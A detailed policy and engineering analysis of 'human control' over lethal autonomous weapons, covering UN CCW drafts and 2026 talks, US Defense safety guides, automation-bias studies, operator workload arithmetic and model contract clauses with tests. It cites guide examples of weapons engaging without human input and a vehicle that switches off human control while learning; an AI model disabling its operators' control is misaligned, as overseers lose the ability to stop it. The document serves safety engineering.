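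### The United Nations draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have joined. A group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement. The chair's working draft, the "rolling text", combined human judgment and human control in one phrase.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for using lethal autonomous weapons lawfully. States should ensure it through measures that include these:

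- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through learning in real time.
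- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

An engineer could test several of these measures. For example, a drone fails if it leaves its perimeter or rewrites its list of targets. The wording "and/or" weakens the fourth measure, because it lets a weapon qualify with a self-destruct timer even if nobody can stop the weapon before the timer runs out. The draft also uses "should" for the whole list, so a state could skip a measure without clearly breaking a rule.

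The position of the phrase was also contentious. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved it from the draft's section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Article 36's *March GGE briefing note* (2025) had called the link between legal compliance and human control central to the whole text. The move kept that link but raised the question of whether control was a new legal duty or only a means of complying with existing ones.

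Human Rights Watch objected that the December version left out an earlier draft's call for effects that are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible, and asked for it to be restored. The omission is a loss for safety engineers, because people can measure reliability in tests but have to argue about what is appropriate to a context.

### Who objected to which words

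The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". "Human" describes both nouns in the original phrase but clearly describes only "judgment" in the new one, so software could arguably exercise the control. Safety engineers have the same problem with the 2021 guide's "control entity", which may be a program.

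The table shows positions from an automatic transcript of one afternoon, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

| Speaker | Position on the wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Supported the new order | The old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the system's operation |
| United Kingdom | Supported the new order | Human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require |
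| Greece | Preferred the old order but accepted the new one | The text made clear that humans exercise the control |
| Canada | Preferred the old order but would accept the new one on a condition | The paragraph had to keep the human role in deciding how much control is necessary |
| Singapore | Objected to "throughout the operation of the system", from an Irish proposal | It seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy |
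| Bangladesh | Objected to "can limit" and "include inter alia" | Such wording could turn essential safeguards into options |
| Red Cross | Called for restoring the number of engagements and a limit to objects that are military by nature | Both would give users concrete guidance |

Greece and the United Kingdom accepted the same wording for nearly opposite reasons. Greece took "control" to mean human control, while the United Kingdom wanted room for other kinds, so the wording will not settle a dispute between them about a particular weapon.

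The Red Cross's delegate took a middle position, saying that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The delegate also noted that some of the listed measures require only that users *can* limit the weapon, and warned against weakening them further.

Singapore also defended the word "anticipated". An attack's legality depends on the effects people could expect beforehand, and the law does not require perfect prediction. If a weapon hit a bus because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, the strike might therefore not breach the rule, although a safety engineer would still record it as a mishap.

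### The September report

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The chair described its contents at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, a description of how people exercise them, and related measures.

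Some states immediately narrowed the requirement. Before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, Turkey said it understood the words "control and human judgment" to create no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, Russia agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but insisted that each state should decide its forms and methods. Russia's position would make it hard for a weapon to fail an international test, because the state that owns the weapon would set the criteria.

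The report lost several safeguards on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary of a Washington Post article by China's Xinhua news agency, describes US and Russian diplomats rewriting the text in a closed meeting, each side with about ten lawyers. They removed requirements for systems to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, for users to consider ethics, and for humans to review AI-identified targets before a strike. The Post relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) summarizes the same article and highlights the human review requirement.

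The Post noted that the 2023 US directive has provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. The comparison is accurate for reliability, since the directive requires tests showing that weapons function as anticipated. It is less accurate for target review, because the directive lets an approved autonomous weapon attack targets that no person has reviewed.

The chair clarified that the UN description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, whatever its intended purpose. A "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the machine picks doesn't count. This definition is close to the US directive's rule on specific target groups, but the directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended modes rather than capability.

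Reactions to the report were mixed. Austria regretted the deletion of important paragraphs and the fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, but called the result a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, that supported negotiations based on the experts' text. The states had expressed that support for drafts that predated the final changes.

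### The November 2026 decision

The parties met again in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments have agreed to start developing rules but have not agreed to make them binding.

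According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty and judges the outcome harshly as a result, but the Associated Press report carried by ABC News gives the same main result.

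The decision leaves the meaning of "control and human judgment" open for up to two more years. Because the convention works by consensus, any state can block a definition. A program can't wait for these talks to produce a test, and a US program has to satisfy the directive regardless.

Congress may add another phrase. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports on a June provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over the lethal use of force. Responsibility differs from both judgment and control, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that they did not consider properly and could not stop.

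### The phrases compared

The last column shows what would count as failure on a reasonable reading of each phrase. A contract that uses one of these phrases should state what counts as failure.

| Phrase | Who must do what | When | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (2023 directive) | Designers must let commanders and operators exercise judgment | During design, for decisions before launch or later | Nothing fixed, until the program states the level it considers appropriate |
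| "Meaningful human control" (Article 36, 2013) | Operators must have adequate information and start the attack by a positive act, and those responsible must answer for the outcome | Before, at the start of and after each attack | An operator approves a target without knowing why the software suggested it |
| "Meaningful human control" (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) | Operators must decide consciously and with enough information, and developers and trainers must ensure effective control | During development and training, and before each use | The operator can't tell whether the attack is lawful, or nobody has tested the weapon properly |
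| Tracking (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) | Designers must make the system respond to relevant human reasons and facts | Throughout the operation | The weapon attacks despite a fact that its commander would have treated as a reason to stop |
| Tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) | At least one person must be able to understand the system and their own responsibility for it | From design to use | Nobody involved is in a position to understand both |
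| Limits on use (Red Cross and SIPRI, 2020; Red Cross, 2021) | Users must limit targets, duration, area and scale, and be able to step in | Before and during each attack | The weapon attacks outside a limit, or users set none |
| Human judgment, later human control, that is "appropriate and meaningful" (Demmick and Alex) | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing, because neither version gives a test |
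| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) | States should ensure human legal assessment, limits on use, and deactivation or self-destruction | Across the weapon's whole life | The weapon changes its mission parameters significantly by itself, or its users can't anticipate its effects |
| "Control and human judgment" (experts' report, September 2026) | States must use both to ensure lawful use, but disagree about whether the control has to be human | Before or during an attack, with no constant control in Turkey's reading | An attack whose expected effects no person has judged; states dispute whether losing contact with the weapon also counts |

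## Turning human control into requirements that can be tested

An inspector can't fail a weapon in a test without knowing who must do what, and how quickly. Policy phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" don't specify this. The safety guides are more specific, and some of their most testable wording is in the older guide.

### Positive control in seven steps

The Department of Defense's 2007 guide defined "positive control" of an unmanned system as the completion of seven functions. The tests in the table are suggestions, not part of the guide.

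| Function | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Someone issues a valid command | Order the machine to arm its weapon in maintenance mode; it should refuse |
| The machine receives the command | Block the signal; the control station should not show the command as delivered |
| The machine acknowledges it | Suppress the reply; the operator should get a warning |
| The machine verifies it | Corrupt part of the message; the machine should reject it |
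| The machine authenticates the sender's authority | Send the command from a station with no authority; the machine should reject it |
| The machine executes it | Compare what the machine does with the order |
| The sender receives notice of the execution | Block the steering; the station should not report a completed turn |

One of the guide's examples fails the authentication test. The controller of one ground vehicle was able to log in to a second vehicle and drive it, although the second vehicle's controller had not handed it over.

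Other examples in the guide could pass all seven tests and still end badly. A pilot orders a hard right turn, and the aircraft turns too late to avoid a collision. The definition sets no time limit, so a late turn still meets it. An operator orders a vehicle off a cliff, and it obeys because the command is valid. A drone landed safely, then accelerated to 130 knots and ran off the runway because its automatically generated mission plan contained that taxi speed. The operator had not spotted the error because the plan was in hexadecimal code. Positive control confirms that a command got through, but not that it was sensible or that the operator understood it.

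The definition works best for remote control, where the operator sends a command for each action. An autonomous drone may need only one command, such as "search this valley". It can complete all seven functions within a second of the command and then spend 40 minutes making choices the command didn't cover. The 2007 guide told programs to define positive control themselves for higher levels of autonomy, and to work out how many machines one person can safely control.

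One way to extend the definition is to apply the seven functions to every command that grants, changes or withdraws a permission, and to require the machine to report each safety-significant decision. A tester can then check whether a valid permission covered each decision.

### Two messages before a weapon fires

The 2007 guide's DSP-15 set a stricter rule for weapons. Firing required at least two independent, validated messages in the right order, normally one to arm the weapon and one to fire it. Each message had to result from a separate action by the authorized entity, and the two should not both originate on the launching platform.

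This rule is easy to test. The tester sends the arming message alone, sends the two messages in reverse order, sends the arming message twice, and checks whether a single button press can generate both messages. The weapon fails the test if it fires in any of these cases.

The rule protects against a single fault, such as a short circuit or a slip of the finger. It doesn't ensure that anyone has considered the target. An authorized entity could be a machine, so two computers could exchange the messages as long as one of them was off the launching platform. One of the guide's examples is a Navy weapon system with an "AUTO-SPECIAL" mode. Once someone switches this mode on, the system finds aircraft or missiles, identifies which are targets, assigns weapons and engages the targets until it has destroyed them, all without human input. The example doesn't make clear whether the mode is supposed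 to satisfy the rule.

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide reduces the rule from a precept to one of the detailed considerations for DSP-4 and replaces "shall" with "should". The messages now come from a "controller entity", a term the glossary doesn't include. Program managers who want the rule should copy it into the contract and specify that a human sends at least the firing message.

### Who may hold control

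The 2007 guide used two overlapping terms. An "authorized entity" was allowed to direct the machine, while a "control entity" was actually directing it. Neither had to be human, because either could be an operator or a "control element", meaning a part of the machine that can make decisions, such as a computer.

The 2021 guide restored one by placing a human command entity above the control entity. In an example under DSP-6, a control entity mistakenly asks for permission to fire on friendly forces, and the command entity recognizes them and refuses. If one program had held both roles, nobody would have caught the mistake.

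The separation weakens if software can pass control on. The guide's introduction allows this, but its glossary does not. A tester can check which version a contractor has followed by having the software that controls a drone try to hand control to a second program.

Handovers of control need a test too. According to the table for OSP-12, the operator giving up a machine keeps positive control until the receiving side confirms that it has all the necessary data. The operator then sends a message telling the receiving side to take over. A tester can cut the connection after each message and check that exactly one side can still steer. The receiving side may be software, so the contract should specify whether a human operator must remain in control after the handover.

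### The 2021 precepts on human control

Six of the Department of Defense's 2021 precepts carry most of the guidance on human control, together with DSP-8, which supports one of them.

| Precept | What it calls for | What a tester can fail | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSP-5 | The machine cannot subvert an authorized human's command or control | The machine ignores a request to return control, or disables the controls | How quickly it must return control |
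| OSP-6 | The operator is aware when autonomous behaviors are in use | No label, diagram or training identifies them | Whether the operator notices a change of mode as it happens |
| OSP-8 | A human consents to firing, or a control entity does so under criteria that the operator set or verified | The weapon fires with neither kind of consent, or outside the criteria | How old or how broad the consent may be |
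| OSP-9 | The operator can take control, "as appropriate and feasible" | Takeover fails in a situation where the program has called it feasible | Who decides what is feasible |
| OSP-10 and DSP-8 | The operator can abort the mission, and the design includes an abort function | There is no abort function, or it does not lead to a safe state | When an abort is not feasible |
| DSP-15 | Similar functions have common controls and displays | Two vehicles have their abort switches in different places | Which functions are similar enough |

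OSP-8 is weaker than it first appears. Software may give the consent it requires if an operator has set or verified criteria such as a place, time or event. The precept's table also allows the launch itself to count as authorization to fire. A weapon could therefore fire an hour after the last human decision and still satisfy OSP-8.

OSP-6 is weak for a different reason. Its table accepts a label on the controller, a diagram in the manual or operator training as ways of making the operator aware, but a trained operator can still miss a mode change during a mission. A better test would be to switch the mode without warning and ask the operator a few seconds later what the machine is doing.

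The table for OSP-10 requires more than the precept itself. It calls for an abort function that is separate from the AI software and suggests that it may need its own command path. An engineer can test this by crashing the AI software and then pressing the abort switch. PSP-5 needs a similar test while the machine is learning, because in one of the guide's examples, a vehicle switches off human control while it learns to get around obstacles and then has a collision that the operator could have prevented.

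### How the wording changed

Several of these precepts were stricter in the draft that Alex presented in 2018.

| Subject | 2018 draft | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | An operator who is aware of undesired or unsafe behavior "shall take full control" | The operator "should have the ability to take control", "as appropriate and feasible" |
| Abort | The operator "must have the ability" | The operator "should have the ability", "if appropriate and feasible" |
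| Criteria for firing | The operator establishes them | The operator establishes or verifies them |
| Transfer of control | The control entity, which could be software, "must maintain" positive and active control | "One operator should maintain" it |

The 2007 guide used both "shall" and "should" in its precepts, while the 2021 guide uses only "should". This change matters less than it seems, because the 2007 guide explained that its choice between the words reflected only the safety community's level of concern, and a precept with either word binds a contractor only once it is in a contract.

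The draft on takeover was also awkward to test a design against, because it placed a duty on the operator rather than the designer. An operator who never noticed the problem would not have breached that duty. The final version describes an ability, which engineers can build and test. The transfer precept became stricter in one respect, because it now names an operator, who must be human.

The serious weakness is the phrase "as appropriate and feasible". It is there for a good reason, since nobody can take over a torpedo that is out of contact under water. But a contractor could also call takeover infeasible because it chose a cheap radio. A program can close this gap by requiring a list of mission phases that states whether takeover and abort are feasible in each, how long they take and, if they are not feasible, why. Both should count as feasible in any phase missing from the list. Testers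 can then fail a machine that exceeds a stated time, and reviewers can reject a poor excuse before anyone builds the machine.

### What people do when they supervise machines

Even if every control works, its operator may not use it well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one battery's system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's later account, the commander had only ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was in an automatic mode and fired. The Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

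Relying too much on a machine's advice is called automation bias. People can also reject good advice from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

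Some of the clearest figures on automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

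Other studies have found smaller effects among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the other nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the result and good reason to hurry.

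The evidence on soldiers is limited but fairly encouraging. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a hypothetical target identification task. The cadets made a first choice, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to these distortions than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison is weakened because the public took the test earlier, when people had less experience with AI, and because the cadets were volunteers. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it doesn't show how an officer would perform several hours into a night shift.

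Time pressure may make matters worse. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes a simulated drone mission in which 135 people had to kill enemies and spare civilians. At each destination, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, just over five seconds in total. The researchers concluded that participants trusted the AI's advice too much. The participants were undergraduates, but a real operator with a long queue of proposals might not have much more time.

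Supervising many machines at once creates the queue. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies for a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The person was able to do this, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. US civil rules for small drones avoid the problem by limiting each pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the pilot has a waiver.

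Sudden changes in the number of drones can also affect operators. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its color and rate their workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but after a small decrease people still reported a higher workload than the new number would normally cause. When the number jumped by eight or more, accuracy fell. The task was much simpler than approving strikes, so the figures don't transfer directly. But a program that tests its operators only at a steady pace could miss the moments when they are most likely to fail.

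### Twelve drones and one operator

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle by comparing how long a robot can go without attention with how long the operator needs to attend to it. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes the limit this way, and *FleetScape* (2026) calls the resulting number "fan-out". In its simplest form, fan-out is the time between one robot's requests divided by the time the operator needs to handle each one.

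In an illustrative example, twelve armed drones search for rocket launchers. Each proposes a strike every four minutes (240 seconds), so the operator receives a proposal every 20 seconds on average. A proper review takes 30 seconds. The fan-out, the maximum number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 240 ÷ 30 = 8.

With twelve drones, 180 proposals arrive in an hour and the operator can review 120 of them. The other 60 would take another half hour, by which time many of the launchers could have moved. The operator could keep up by cutting each review to 20 seconds, but this would mean skipping a third of the work, most easily by trusting the software.

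Eight drones are still too many, because proposals don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, each review takes time *S*, and the operator is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before a review is *uS*/(2(1 − *u*)).

| Drones | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before review | Average time from proposal to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15 s | 45 s |
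| 6 | 75% | 45 s | 75 s |
| 7 | 88% | 105 s | 135 s |
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Operators also do more than review proposals. If an operator approves half of them and watches the target for the last 20 seconds before each weapon release, the average work per proposal rises to 40 seconds, and the maximum number of drones per operator drops from eight to six. Two operators with twelve drones would then have no time to spare. Three operators with four drones each would be busy about two thirds of the time, which leaves some room for surges.

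### A model requirement

The following clauses turn the example into contract language. A program would have to replace the numbers with its own measurements.

1. ***Information.** Before approval, the display shall show the operator the target's position, an image less than 60 s old, the reason for the proposal, and any people or civilian vehicles that the sensors have detected within 200 m of the target.*
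2. ***Time.** The operator shall have at least 30 s to review each proposal. The system shall send one operator no more than ten proposals in any ten minutes, with no more than two awaiting an answer at once. A proposal that receives no answer shall lapse.*
3. ***Authority.** Only an operator whom the command entity has named for that drone may approve the target and, by a separate action, order the weapon's release. The drone shall require both messages in that order. Software shall not send either message or transfer this authority.*
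4. ***Ability to stop.** Until the weapon's release, the drone shall cancel an attack within 2 s of the operator's stop command, even if the targeting software has failed.*
5. ***Expiry.** Approval shall expire after 120 s, or at once if the drone loses track of the target or detects people near it who were not on the display.*
6. ***Lost link.** After 2 s without a valid signal, the drone shall cancel any attack in which it has not yet released the weapon, delete all approvals and fly to a preset point. It shall not carry out earlier commands when the link returns.*

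The limit of ten proposals leaves some margin. Even if the operator approved all ten and watched every target, the work would take 500 of the 600 seconds.

Each clause can fail a test:

| Clause | Test | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Park a bus in the sensors' view, 100 m from the target | The display omits a bus that the sensors detected |
| Time | Have twelve drones send proposals at once and leave them unanswered | The operator has three waiting, or the system treats silence as approval |
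| Authority | Reverse the two messages, then send them from another station, then have software send them | The drone releases its weapon in any of these cases |
| Ability to stop | Crash the targeting software during an attack and press stop | The attack continues for more than 2 s |
| Expiry | Order the release 121 s after approval | The drone releases its weapon |
| Lost link | Cut the link after the operator orders a release but before the order arrives, and restore it five minutes later | The drone carries out the old order |

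The test for the last clause resembles an example in both Department of Defense guides. In the example, a drone loses its link just after receiving an order to fire, turns for home and then regains contact. Unless its designers have planned for this, nobody knows whether it will still fire.

These tests check the equipment, but the program also has to check whether operators notice wrong proposals. It can do this in a simulator by mixing wrong proposals with correct ones. If operators reject all of 59 independent, representative wrong proposals, the program can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20. It should also count the correct proposals that operators reject, since an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

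The planted errors should be rare, because research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, the test needs 1,180 proposals. At one proposal a minute, the test takes nearly 20 hours, which the program can divide among several operators and shifts.

The strongest objection to the model requirement concerns the lost-link clause. An enemy with a jammer could cancel every attack, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy in the first place. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide leaves room for a compromise. Its table for DSP-14 advises against attacking new targets after an unexpected communications failure, but not against attacking those an operator has already selected, provided the authorization has a suitable expiry time. A program that accepts this could replace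 the last clause with the following:

*After losing the link, the drone may complete an attack for which it has already received both messages, if it has tracked the target without a break and the approval has not expired. It shall not begin any other attack.*

With this version, the operator can't stop the drone for up to two minutes. The program should record that period as a hazard and have the appropriate official accept the risk.
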